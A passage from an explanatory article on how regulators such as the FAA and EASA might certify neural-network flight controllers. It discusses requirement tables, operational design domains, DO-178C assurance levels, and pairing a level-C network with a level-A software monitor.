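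The FAA similarly continues to apply its existing rules, which require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. But its *Artificial Intelligence* page states that assuring the safety of systems with machine learning can't rely on traditional design assurance. A requirement table fits within the existing rules because it can state the intended function precisely, but it is not a substitute for traditional design assurance.

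*FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the FAA's warning that learning in operation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. The network that improves on average while failing in every turn is an example. The FAA is more comfortable with frozen networks. Slides by FAA (2024) describe learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms.

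Neither EASA's September paper nor the committee's slides mention tabular or formal requirements, and none of the seven guiding principles in the FAA roadmap concerns the notation of requirements. The slides only summarize a long draft, so the omission there is weak evidence about the standard itself. The formal methods supplement to DO-178C already allows formal requirements for conventional software. Developers of a neural controller are therefore free to use tables, but they would have to persuade the authority case by case that the tables are useful.

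A table may fit most naturally in the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains that this domain also guides the selection, collection and preparation of the training data. The 2026 paper adds that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use for such objectives. The F-15's table of limits on altitude, angle of attack and roll rate already had the right form. A requirement table could also state the required behaviour within those limits, so that the same ranges define the training data, the tests and the region covered by any proof.

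Developers can't use the draft standard if the safety assessment calls for anything stricter than level C, which corresponds to a major failure but not a catastrophic one. In the fault-tolerance function of a flight control system, a network that alone supplied the pitch rate would need level A, because a wrong value could make a fighter uncontrollable. That network would be outside the standard's scope however good its requirements table was.

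Splitting the function between the network and a conventional software monitor might make certification possible. SAE's aircraft systems guideline, ARP4754, allows a lower assurance level for one of two independent functions in some designs where only the failure of both would be catastrophic. Developers could then build the network to level C and the monitor, which substitutes Est for a bad output, to level A. They could trace each row of the table to code in the monitor, following DO-178C. Rushby considers it "(sort of) known" how to certify monitored systems of this kind. The developers would still have to show that the monitor catches every dangerous output in time and that Est is accurate enough to fly on.
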